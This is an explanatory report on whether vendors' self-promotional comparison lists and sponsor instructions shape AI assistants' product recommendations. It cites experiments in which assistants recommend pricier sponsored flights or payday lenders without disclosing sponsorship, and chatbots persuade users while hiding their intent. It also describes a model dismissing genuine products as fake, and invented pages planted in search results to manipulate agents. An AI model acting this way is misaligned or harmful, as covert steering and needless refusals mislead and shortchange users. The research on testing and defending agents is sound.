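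This check can detect a gradual trend but not a cause that operates within a single answer. For example, if ChatGPT happened to search for "Alder vs Zendesk" in one run, it would probably find Alder's list, and it would probably also mention Alder, because Alder was already a candidate before the search. Seer Interactive goes further and argues that the model selects the brands it will recommend before it looks for sources. If so, some citations result from the choice rather than cause it.

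*From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) provides some evidence on branded searches. It analyzes 34,960 answers by GPT and Gemini to questions that named no brand. For questions where the brand's own website was among the sources in some runs but not in others, Tannenbaum kept only runs in which none of the agent's search queries named the brand. The brand was still mentioned 40 percentage points more often on GPT and 49 points more often on Gemini when its site was among the sources.

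Branded searches therefore can't explain the whole gap. But Tannenbaum counted any page on the brand's site, including product pages, and an agent could pick a brand first and then cite its home page. Tannenbaum, whose company works on AI visibility, describes the results as observational.

In the same data, whether earlier answers had mentioned a brand predicted its next mention better than the current searches and sources did. Given one answer that mentioned the brand and one that didn't, a predictive model using only earlier mentions would pick the right one about 94% of the time for GPT, compared with 88% for a model using only current searches and sources. Using both raised this to 96%. Earlier mentions may reflect a brand's fame, but they may also reflect the same pages turning up every time.

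According to Rijo, the assistant recommended nobody in 63.9% of the answers that cited a self-promotional list. It gave a balanced overview instead, in which the list's publisher could appear as one option among several. This would explain why mentions rose by 20 points and recommendations by only three. Publishers got the most recommendations from lists of four to ten brands, and fewer from lists of two or three brands or 11 to 15.

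### Position in the list

A vendor that ranks itself first also hopes to be placed prominently in the AI's answer. Allsopp recorded by hand where 750 "best" lists cited by ChatGPT, 250 each for software, consumer products and agencies, placed a brand that ChatGPT had mentioned. These brands tended to be near the top of the lists.

Part of this pattern arises because many lists are too short to have a tenth place. Allsopp therefore also divided each list into thirds, and the top third still contained more of the mentioned brands than either of the others. The pattern was weaker but in the same direction in a separate set of lists with ten or more items.

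Fame could explain this pattern too. Reviewers rank Salesforce highly for some of the same reasons that ChatGPT recommends it, so ChatGPT's recommendations could match their rankings even if the order of the lists had no effect on it. Allsopp declines to draw a firm conclusion about the cause. Some of the lists weren't written by vendors, so the pattern may not hold when vendors rank themselves first.

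A related experiment suggests that such a pattern can shrink considerably under controlled conditions. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) studied the order of pages in search results, not the order of products on a page. Their GPT-5.4 agent cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of the results and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place, a gap of 42.3 points. They then swapped two pages that supported the same fact in saved search results and had the model answer again. Moving a page above its competitor raised its chance of being cited by 7.9 points in the main test and not at all in a second one.

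The two figures aren't fully comparable, since a swap could move a page by fewer than four places. But search engines put more relevant pages first, which probably explains much of the original gap. The effect of position within a list could also shrink if someone tested it.

### Answers that change by themselves

AI answers also vary a good deal when nothing on the web has changed. *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing*, by Vikati and Ong, describes a test by their firm, Amplifying. The firm worded a question four ways for each of 33 product categories, then put each of the 132 questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode three times, for 792 conversations in total.

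ChatGPT was highly consistent for only 16 of the 132 questions (12.1%). When asked for the best travel credit card without an annual fee, it recommended a Bank of America card, then a Chase card some hours later, and then one from Bilt. ChatGPT and AI Mode agreed 47% of the time.

Vikati and Ong measured consistency with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two answers share divided by the number of distinct items across both. For ChatGPT, it averaged 27.8% overall and 31.2% for answers from training data. Answers based on a web search, the ones a vendor's list could influence, were less consistent, at 14.4%.

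This variation can make a useless list look successful. Suppose agents recommend Alder in 30% of answers, and its new list has no effect. If Alder's maker checks one answer before publishing the list and one afterwards, the chance that Alder is missing from the first and present in the second is:

> 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%

So about one in five vendors in this position would conclude that their list had worked. Another 21% would see Alder disappear and might conclude that the list had done harm.

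The remedy is to ask many times and compare rates. SparkToro, a marketing research firm, found less than a 1-in-100 chance that ChatGPT or Google's AI would give the same list of brands twice, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*. But how often a brand appeared was steadier than its position. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) reports that three assistants each named their favourite brand on a topic in 70% to 76% of answers, even though the questions differed. The favourites seem to stay while the rest of the list changes, which leaves a published comparison more room to influence the lower places than the top one.

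### A new conference and a known product

*Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires (AI SEO Experiment)* (Makosiewicz, 2026) describes an Ahrefs test that is the closest thing to an experiment on real brands. Ahrefs published 34 self-promotional pages on five websites, including its own. Some promoted Evolve, its new conference, and others promoted Brand Radar, its tool for tracking AI answers. Ahrefs collected 9,886 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot between February 7 and May 31, 2026. The first pages went online on February 13, so the first six days served as a baseline.

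Evolve later appeared in 72 combinations of question and assistant where it had not appeared during the baseline. Of these new mentions, 82% were in answers that cited one of Ahrefs' pages. For Ahrefs' tools, the share was 6%, and the other 94% came from third-party content. Ahrefs was already well known, so the assistants could draw on many other pages about it.

Six days is a short baseline. If an assistant names Evolve in 5% of its daily answers to a question, there is a 74% chance that it won't name Evolve in a given six-day period, but it would almost certainly do so at least once over the next 108 days. Some of the 72 combinations could therefore have gone from no mentions to at least one without any new pages.

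The results for Copilot are harder to explain by chance. Its rate of mentioning Evolve rose from about zero before the launch to 39% in March, 57% in April and 65% in May. Perplexity's rate hardly changed, and ChatGPT never named Evolve for that question. Ordinary publicity for the event may have contributed, since there was no comparison with a similar conference that had no new pages. But the difference between Evolve and the established tools is what one would expect if lists mainly help brands that are new to AI systems.

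Even Evolve was missing from 43% of the answers that cited one of the conference pages, and from 74% of the answers where the assistant found such a page but didn't cite it. For the tools, these shares were 11% and 15%.

How often Evolve appeared also depended on the query. It was in 66.4% of answers about the best conferences on search engine optimization (SEO), Ahrefs' field, but in only 15.8% of answers about the best marketing conferences. Makosiewicz suggests that a list works best when the brand would be a believable answer even without the list.

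### Why the results are compatible

| Study | AI services | What counts as success | Rate when the answer cites the vendor | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | Google AI Overviews | Google names the product as a pick | 31% | None |
| Scrunch, via Rijo | Seven services | The assistant names the brand | 39% | 19% without the citation |
| Scrunch, via Rijo | Seven services | The assistant actively suggests the brand | 7% | 4% without the citation |
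| Makosiewicz, new conference | Four assistants | The assistant names the conference | 57% | Six days before publication |
| Makosiewicz, known tools | Four assistants | The assistant names Ahrefs | 89% | Six days before publication |

Ray seems to show that self-promotional lists backfire, and Scrunch that they help. In Scrunch's data, 61% of the answers that cited a list didn't mention its publisher, but publishers were mentioned twice as often when their lists were cited. A list can therefore be worth publishing even if most answers that cite it leave out the vendor, as long as the vendor would have been mentioned even less often without it.

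Ray's 31% and Scrunch's 7% both measure recommendations but define them differently. Ray counted a product as recommended if Google named it as a pick. Scrunch required the assistant to actively suggest the brand and counted neutral descriptions separately. Ray's definition probably falls between Scrunch's two categories, and the 31% falls between Scrunch's two figures.

The platforms also differ. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) reports that two providers' recommendations overlapped less (0.35 on the Jaccard index) than the same model's did when researchers asked it again on the same day (0.50 to 0.61). Results from Google's AI Overviews therefore may not hold for ChatGPT, and Evolve's results on Copilot clearly did not hold there.

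### Did Google change, or do famous brands win anyway?

Ray believes that Google has recently separated the pages it cites from the brands it recommends, so it may still use a little-known vendor's list as a source but no longer relies on the vendor's assessment of itself. Ray shows that the recommended brands had far more links and mentions elsewhere than the vendors that Google cited but left out. For "best HR software", Google recommended BambooHR, Workday and Gusto, among others, and left out PeopleForce and HR Acuity.

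This would also appear if Google had changed nothing and had always preferred well-known brands. Ahrefs' *Google Seems More Biased Towards Big Brands Than ChatGPT and Perplexity* (2025) described such a preference in July 2025, almost a year before Ray's study.

Ray found that for "best project management software", Google cited self-promotional lists by Wrike, Paymo, Celoxis and Kanbanchi but recommended Asana, Monday, ClickUp and Notion. This could happen without any preference for famous brands. If several of the lists name Asana, as in Penn's example of company D, an agent that only counted how often each name appeared could reach the same result.

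The Ahrefs experiment also favours the simpler explanations. Assistants often cited a conference page without mentioning Evolve. None of the four assistants was AI Overviews, so a change specific to Google's search answers can't explain those omissions, though other companies may have made similar changes.

AI recommendations don't depend only on a brand's fame. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports experiments in which models almost always chose known brands when the products were otherwise identical. When the products differed in quality, this dominance disappeared, and the products' characteristics explained 82% of the variation. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) found very limited evidence of a bias towards popular brands in six models. The models often left out large, established brands when the prompt named only a product category.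 In Ray's own data, Google left out Paylocity, whose website has about as many links as those of the recommended HR brands.

A brand's reputation across the web and how often the lists name it are enough to explain Ray's 69%. Google may also have made a change, but the study can't show it because its three dates lie within eight weeks and Ray reports one combined rate for them. Ray says little-known vendors now appear in the answers less often than before, but gives no earlier count.

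The tool Ray used can retrieve AI Overviews from past dates, so someone could look up the 2025 results for the same vendors. If Google changed, vendors whose lists and reputations stayed the same should have lost recommendations at about the same time, and only on Google. If the recommendations always went to famous brands, the recommendation rate should be roughly as low in 2025.

### An experiment that would decide it

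Selvam and Ghosh's method could answer most of the causal question. Their software saves everything an agent read during its research, changes one item, checks that everything else is identical, and has the model write the answer again. Researchers could save sessions in which an agent found a vendor's list, then generate 50 answers with the list and 50 without it. They could also keep the list but delete the vendor's own entry, or move that entry from first place to last.

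This would also test whether the list helps competitors. If Typeform appears equally often after researchers remove Pollfish's article, it didn't need the article's mention. The repetitions are essential because Selvam and Ghosh found that 15% of yes-or-no citation decisions changed when the model answered again from the same saved material.

A replay can't show how a new page changes the search results, for instance by pushing an independent review off the first page, and only Google could run a replay on AI Overviews. So researchers would also need to publish lists on the live web and later remove them. This would resemble the test of a little-known product suggested above, but with many vendors and several AI services. Researchers could recruit several hundred vendors, some well known and some obscure, and randomly choose half of each group to publish a list.

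The vendors without a list would show how much recommendations change for other reasons, and comparing the two groups would show whether fame matters. To avoid Ray's problem with repeated observations, the researchers should compare average rates per vendor instead of treating every answer as independent. They should also count mentions and recommendations separately.

Measuring a change in recommendations would take far more data than measuring a change in mentions. With independent answers and the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, about 80 answers in each group would be enough to detect a rise in mentions from 19% to 39%. Detecting a rise in recommendations from 4% to 7% would take about 900 in each group, and more if answers to the same question resemble each other. A vendor that checks ten answers a week would need almost two years to collect 900, and the AI models would have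 changed by then.

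## How language models weigh the source of a claim

If Cedar's blog ranks Cedar first and an independent tester ranks Alder first, a careful buyer would trust the tester more. Experiments suggest that AI agents also trust some sources more than others, but largely based on how familiar or authoritative they look. Few experiments test whether agents consider what a source stands to gain.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic test of source preference, a model's tendency to pick items from some websites over equally suitable items from others. The study gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or academic papers. Each model wrote a search query, received up to ten results with a title, some text and a web address, and selected those that suited the request. A separate model, which couldn't see where the results came from,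 judged which of the user's requirements each result met. It agreed with human judges about as often as the judges agreed with one another.

### Measuring a preference for a site

Amazon's items might be better or appear higher in the results, so counting how often agents choose them wouldn't reveal a preference for Amazon. Song and colleagues therefore compared items from different sites only if they appeared in the same list and met the same requirements. They also ran the agent on every rotation of each list, so that each item appeared once in every position. If an Amazon item and a Walmart item matched, they compared how the agent treated each one in first place, then in second place, and so on.

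Another problem is that a site looks popular if its matched competitors are mostly sites that agents avoid. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this. It is often used to rate players who have faced different opponents, and here it gives each site a rating, β, with the average site at zero. The rating determines the preference score:

> preference score = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν × e^(β/2))

The score is the agent's selection rate for an item from this site minus its selection rate for a matching item from an average site. The three terms in the denominator are the relative weights of the possible outcomes: the agent selects only this site's item, selects only the average site's item, or treats them alike by selecting both or neither. ν determines how common the third outcome is.

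Suppose e^β is 4 and ν is 5. The weights are then 4, 1 and 10, which add up to 15. The agent selects only this site's item in 4 of 15 cases (27%) and only the other item in 1 of 15 (7%), so the preference score is 20 percentage points.

All 12 models preferred some sites and avoided others in all three domains. For the four most common sites in each domain, 110 of the 144 combinations of model and site showed a statistically significant preference. The median score was 15 points for preferred sites and −18 for avoided ones. Preferences were mostly similar across models. All 12 preferred Walmart, by 11 to 25 points, but only two preferred Target. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half of the 12 avoided Expedia.

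### When the worse item wins

Song and colleagues then compared pairs of items that met the same requirements except for one, counting only the cases in which the agent selected exactly one item. The agent selected the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from an avoided site. It did so 2% of the time when the sites were swapped, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral. These figures are medians across models and domains.

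For example, a buyer might ask for wireless, waterproof headphones under $100. An agent that prefers a certain shop could choose that shop's headphones even though they aren't waterproof, passing over a pair that meets all three requirements. The 68% covers only comparisons with this mismatch, so it doesn't mean agents make this mistake in most searches.

The list of requirements also leaves out things a buyer may care about. If a site's descriptions are more detailed or its products are better in other ways, agents could favour its items for those reasons rather than because of the site's name. Two further tests addressed this possibility.

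In the first, the researchers hid the web addresses and masked the sites' names in the same search results, then restored them. Restoring them raised the scores of preferred sites by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9. In nine of the 11 models compared, the address alone produced more than 80% of the change. These shifts are much smaller than the median scores, which were 15 for preferred sites and −18 for avoided ones. The figures cover different sets of sites, but much of the preference probably comes from something other than the visible name, such as how a site describes its products.

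In the second test, the agent chose between two matched items, one from a preferred site and one from an avoided site. The researchers swapped only the displayed sources. Every model in every domain chose items more often under the preferred name. In shopping, the advantage ranged from 19 points for GPT-5.4-nano to 65 for Llama 4 Maverick. A 65-point advantage means the agent chose the item with the preferred name about 82% of the time.

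The swap had a much larger effect than hiding the names, probably because the agent had to choose between two similar items. A slight preference can decide such a choice every time. In a list of ten, the agent could select several items or none.

### How a preference can arise

A model's preference for a site can be a reasonable guess about whether the site's items will meet a user's requirements. Sites whose items met users' requirements more often tended to have higher preference scores, and a model may have learned this connection during training. The preference becomes a problem when the model relies on the site's name even though it could check the item itself.

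Song and colleagues tested this explanation by training three smaller models on pairs of products from invented shops. The training always rewarded choosing the better product, but in one version the better product came from the same shop 80% of the time. Afterwards, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when both products were equally good. When the shop had the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time. Training that rewards only good choices can therefore still bias a model towards a particular shop.

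Balanced training can also remove such a bias. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54% to 63% of pairs of equal products. After training in which each shop had the better product half the time, they did so in 50% to 52%.

Agents rely more on a site's reputation when listings lack information. When a buyer asked for a low price and the listings gave no price, some agents reasoned that the preferred shop was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both listings reduced how often agents chose the preferred shop by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Agents may make similar guesses about software vendors that hide their prices.

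Telling the agents that a site's address was unrelated to the price changed the share by at most 1.3 points, while telling them that the avoided shop was usually cheap reduced it by 7 to 23 points. But the second instruction replaces one assumption with another, and whoever writes it must first know which shop the model avoids.

### Familiar names in the right context

How strongly models favor a well-known source depends on the subject. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 12 models chose between items with equivalent content attributed to different news outlets, journals or shops. The models chose Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics but only 51% for groceries. They also chose the New England Journal of Medicine far more often for medical papers than for computer vision papers.

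A model's knowledge about a source helps only if the model recognizes the source. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it saw the full name, but 53% of the time when it saw the account name @apfactcheck. A model that misses this connection may also fail to connect vpnMentor with ExpressVPN, which has the same owner. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could imitate familiar names to exploit a model's trust in them.

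Models' stated source preferences often differed from the choices they made when judging content, so asking a model which sources it prefers is a poor way to find out. Instructions to ignore the source also had little effect.

### Pages made to mislead

Earlier research on how models judge evidence looked more at the text itself. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) collected 2,208 web paragraphs that took a side on 238 yes-or-no questions. The paper by Aggarwal and colleagues that introduced GEO as a research problem studied how to make a page more visible in AI answers. But a visible page can still fail to win a recommendation, as the vendors in Ray's study found.

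In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, they replaced up to three of the top search results with pages invented for the test, which promoted a product or service. Another model then judged whether each answer recommended the promoted option.

| Model | Share of manipulated cases in which it recommended the promoted option |
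|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 14.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% |

Each rate covers 264 cases. Because the researchers made sure the invented pages appeared in the search results, the rates don't show how often such attacks would succeed on the live web. They would also miss an answer that became more favourable to the promoted product without recommending it.

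Text hidden from human readers rarely worked. Pages that looked like credible sources worked much better, especially when several seemed to agree. With Gemini 3 Flash, one such page succeeded in 39% of cases, two in 55% and three in 77%. Repeating a single source or changing its position in the results made almost no difference. The model apparently gave less weight to an obvious repeat than to a new site, but it didn't detect that the sites had a common origin. Paid placements on several sites could exploit the same weakness.

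The two models that best resisted the invented pages seem to have done so in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the pages as possibly coordinated and used the remaining results. GPT-5.4-mini searched less and seems to have relied more on what it had learned in training.

The researchers tried two defences on three of the weaker models. A prompt telling the model to scrutinize sources and check them against one another lowered the rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. Running the models inside OpenClaw, a widely available agent program, lowered the rate for the other two but raised Gemini's to 34.1%.

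Models can also wrongly reject genuine products. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given only genuine search results for ten questions about OpenClaw add-ons, yet in eight cases it dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten properly. When invented pages promoted a fake add-on, Claude rejected it every time, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted it every time. An agent as cautious as Claude was in these tests could make it hard for a genuine new company to get recommended.

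A self-promotional comparison page tests something different, because the product is real and the vendor usually publishes the page on its own site. Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score therefore doesn't show that the model would discount Cedar's ranking of itself.

### Popularity, authority and praise

Ordinary marketing language can influence models even without invented pages. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, tested this with sets of about five options, one of them slightly better than the rest. In the shopping tests, the best product met every requirement and each of the others missed one. The researchers then added a false claim to one of the weaker products and checked whether the model still chose the best one.

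A claim of high sales reduced accuracy by at least 18 points for all four leading models tested, with GPT-4o falling from 86% to 66.5%. An invented prestigious brand reduced it by 5.5 to 10 points. A "flash sale" message reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by 18 points but hardly affected the other models. Authority mattered more when the models selected academic papers. A false affiliation with a famous laboratory reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by more than 30.

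High sales can be evidence of quality, so it is reasonable to consider them, but letting them outweigh a requirement the buyer stated is a mistake. Such claims matter mainly in close decisions. When GPT-4o chose between job candidates, false claims had almost no effect if the best candidate met three criteria and the others met only one. Vendors' lists often compare products that are hard to tell apart, so claims can have more effect there.

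A prompt that warned GPT-4o about such biases reduced the loss caused by claimed sales from 19.5 points to 8.5. Training two smaller models on 50 worked examples usually improved their resistance too, but that test covered only job applications.

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, studied text that sellers write about their own products. AI agents often choose tools, such as a weather service, from directories in which each provider describes its own tool. Wang gave two small OpenAI models pairs of descriptions that differed in one respect and had them pick a tool. Adding four kinds of praise, such as calling the tool "world-class" or popular, raised its share of choices by about 43 percentage points.

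Adding a checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped about as much as adding one superlative, which any provider could write.

Neither model ever chose a tool that didn't cover the required region or language, even when the tool was praised. But with praise, GPT-5.4-nano chose a tool whose numerical limit was too low 51% of the time, up from 16% without it. In one task, the file was 300 megabytes but the praised tool accepted only five. When Wang put the limits in separate fields and removed the sales text, the model chose a suitable tool 88% of the time, compared with 49% when the limits and praise appeared together in prose.

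The invented pages in the previous test had almost no effect on GPT-5.4-mini, but praise in this test did. The difference in tasks could explain this. A model asked a health question can reject an unknown product and rely on what it already knows, but Wang's models had to choose one of two unfamiliar tools. An agent comparing obscure help desk products probably faces a choice more like the one in Wang's test.

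### Familiarity and independence

A source can be familiar to a model without being independent. A site may appear often in the training data because many people write about it, but this doesn't show who pays the site.

| | Publisher gains from the recommendation | Publisher gains nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the model | Shopify's blog, Forbes Advisor | A famous tester that takes no commissions |
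| Unfamiliar to the model | Cedar's blog | A small tester that takes no commissions |

An agent that prefers familiar sources would favour the top row, while a buyer worried about conflicts of interest would favour the right-hand column. Both would choose the famous tester over Cedar's blog, but they would rank Shopify's blog and the small tester in opposite orders.

The source-preference experiments mostly compare sites without regard to who profits. Booking.com and Expedia both sell hotel bookings, so independence is unlikely to explain why the models prefer one and avoid the other. The same reasoning applies to Walmart and Target. A familiar name may still be useful to the buyer, for instance as a sign that a shop is unlikely to be a scam.

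A better test would put the same help desk list, with Cedar in first place, on two equally unfamiliar sites, one published by Cedar and the other by a tester with nothing to sell. If agents recommended Cedar equally often from both, they would be ignoring the conflict of interest. Repeating the test with and without a clear ownership notice would show whether agents need the notice to take the conflict into account. Published tests of this kind are hard to find.

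### Experiments that vary the incentive

People do take a source's incentives into account. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on how AI agents handle attempts to influence them, cites research showing that people find a scientific study less credible once they learn that private money funded it.

The closest equivalent for language models is Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*. They described people recommending something to a buyer in finance, real estate or medicine, and varied both how much the person would earn and how close the person was to the buyer. The researchers compared the models' judgements with a formula for what a rational listener would conclude. It assumes that the person giving advice weighs the buyer's interests against their own:

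> value of giving the advice = λ × buyer's gain + (1 − λ) × adviser's gain

Here λ is the weight, from 0 to 1, that an adviser gives the buyer's interests, and 1 − λ is the weight they give their own. Suppose a friend would earn $1,000 if a buyer chose Alder, but the choice would leave the buyer $500 worse off. If λ is 0.5, the value to the friend of recommending Alder is −$250 + $500 = $250, so the friend would recommend it. If λ is 0.8, the value is −$400 + $200 = −$200, and the friend wouldn't. A recommendation from a friend who cares more about the buyer is therefore better evidence that Alder suits the buyer.

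Four large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed this logic well. The correlation between their judgements and the formula ranged from 0.79 to 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. Models trained to reason step by step did worse, with correlations of 0.72 for o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

The good results didn't carry over to real advertising. Wu and colleagues gave three of the models transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The models rated the product's quality, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal. The correlation with the formula was below 0.2 for every model and prompt. Adding a sentence that asked the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives usually raised the correlation, but to no more than 0.31.

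The drop may be partly due to every segment being sponsored. The incentives probably varied less than in the invented stories, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation. But the models also tended to do better on the shortest transcripts than on the longest, which suggests that other details interfered with their judgments. A comparison page has many such details, including prices, features and verdicts on a dozen products. It may also omit the publisher's interest, whereas the invented stories stated the payment outright.

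Two other experiments varied a "Sponsored" label. One of them, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), used a mock shop with eight products per page and randomly assigned labels. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, the "Sponsored" label lowered the rate to 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0% with GPT-4.1 and 7.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised it to 24.3%, 19.9% and 42.6%, respectively. The advertising label thus reduced selection slightly, while the shop's endorsement increased it much more, even though the shop also has an interest in selling products.

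In an exploratory part of Wang's study, five models chose between a tool described plainly and one described in language full of sales claims. Labeling the second tool "Sponsored" reduced its share of choices by 26 to 34 points for four of the models, but by only 3 for DeepSeek-V3. The effect is larger than in the mock shop, perhaps because the models had only two options and little other information. Most models still chose the sponsored tool more often than the plain one.

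A general warning affected the models' choices much less than the label did. When the instructions said that some tools were commercial partners, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its choices noticeably, by 12 points. Unlike the warning, the label showed which tool had a commercial interest. Most self-promotional lists don't clearly disclose that the vendor is behind them, so they give an agent even less help than the warning.

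## When the company behind the agent is paid as well

An answer about help desk software can involve two conflicts of interest. If an agent repeats a ranking from Cedar's blog, Cedar's maker benefits. If Cedar's maker also pays the company that runs the agent, that company benefits too. Either conflict can occur without the other. An agent with no advertisers can still repeat Cedar's ranking, and an agent whose operator earns a commission on Cedar can recommend it while citing only independent tests.

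The operator's conflict is harder for a buyer to check than a publisher's. A buyer can open a cited page and look for its publisher, but can't see the instructions the operator gave the model.

### Models with a sponsor in their instructions

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, April 2026), from Princeton University and the University of Washington, tested what models do when those instructions name sponsors. In the test, 23 models acted as assistants on a flight booking website. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model saw two flights with similar schedules. One cost $500 to $699, and the other, from a sponsoring airline, cost $1,200 to $1,500. The instructions asked the model to favour sponsors but didn't require it to. The researchers drew the sponsors at random for each trial, so a preference for certain airlines can't explain the results.

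Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the customer asked to book the cheaper flight, and the researchers checked whether the model still brought up the sponsored one.

| Model | Recommended the expensive flight | Brought up the sponsored flight unasked | Of those answers, didn't clearly disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
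| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 43% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 94% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 63% | 100% |

The last two columns average results over two kinds of customer and cover only answers in which the model reasoned before replying. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the five to recommend the expensive flight, but it never disclosed the sponsorship in these answers. The researchers found no false statements about the flights from any model.

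The paper gives different figures in different places, so accounts of the study can differ. For how often GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored flight, the abstract gives 94%, which is the rate for poorer customers when the model reasons first. The introduction gives 88%, which is the average over all conditions. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the text gives 28% to 50% but the results table gives 56% to 69%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

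On average, models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of high-status customers, such as neurosurgeons, and to 49% of lower-status customers, such as warehouse workers. Income may not be the only reason for the difference, because the high-status customers were mostly travelling for pleasure, while the others had a family emergency or a problem with their landlord.

A follow-up experiment stated the customer's wealth and the website's commission, which was 1%, 10% or 20% of the ticket price. The researchers then fitted this formula to each model's choices:

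> log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheap price − expensive price) / customer's wealth + γ × commission in dollars

Here α is the model's starting tendency. The price difference is negative, so a large β means that the model recommends the sponsored flight less often when the extra cost would hurt the customer more. A large γ means that it recommends the flight more often when the website earns more. After the researchers put both effects on a common scale, Gemini 3 Pro had a β of 2.57 and a γ of 0.01, so it responded to the customer's loss but hardly at all to the commission. GPT-5.1 responded to both, with a β of 0.81 and a γ of 0.35. Across all the models, the response to commission was less consistent than the response to the customer's loss. Many models seem to favour a sponsor because the instructions name one, regardless of how much it pays.

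### Roles and loyalties

Operators usually give a model a role, and the role could itself encourage selling. Wu and colleagues tried three versions of their instructions, which told the model it was either a travel assistant or a customer service agent. The wording made no significant difference to the recommendations.

In another experiment, the instructions called the model an "AI assistant" and told it to promote certain study services when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. The user needed help with a maths problem. Every model tried to solve it directly, but Grok 4.1 Fast also mentioned a sponsor in 47% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, while GPT-5.1 never did. A model therefore doesn't need a sales role to promote a sponsor. But every version of the instructions named sponsors, so the study can't show whether a role alone, such as "assistant for this shop",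 would bias a model towards what the shop wants to sell.

The same wording had worse results when the sponsors were payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans, and the user needed money. Nine of the ten models in the comparison suggested a lender in at least 60% of their answers, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1%.

Telling a model to put the customer first works only for some models. When Wu and colleagues told the assistant to act only in the customer's best interests, most models recommended the expensive flight less often, though many still did so sometimes. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often at rates above 90%. An operator that has told its model to put customers first still needs to test whether it does.

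*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test on ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and the OpenAI models 53.0%. These rates depend on details that papers often omit. In a first attempt, the model that judged the answers ran out of space before giving a verdict, and the measured rate was only 4.7%.

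They also found that users could reduce the rates to 1.0% and 0% by asking for a neutral comparison table first. When two flights are similar, a table makes the price difference hard to miss. It would help much less if its facts came from Cedar's blog, because the conflict of interest would then be in the source rather than the instructions.

### Whether buyers follow

A sponsored recommendation matters only if people act on it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 frequent readers of e-books chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

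When an ordinary search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of participants picked one. When a chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which wasn't significantly more. When the chatbot was told to persuade people, 61.2% picked a sponsored book. With a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning added, 55.5% still did, and that difference could be due to chance.

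Few participants noticed the persuasion. Of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot without a label, 22.3% reported any bias. When the chatbot also had instructions to hide its intent, 14.6% reported bias, and 40.7% still picked a sponsored book.

The stakes were low, since participants got the book free and most preferred a dollar in cash when the researchers offered one instead. Someone choosing software for a company would probably check more carefully. But the results suggest that buyers should worry more about what an operator tells its model to say than about which product comes first.

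### What AI companies are paid

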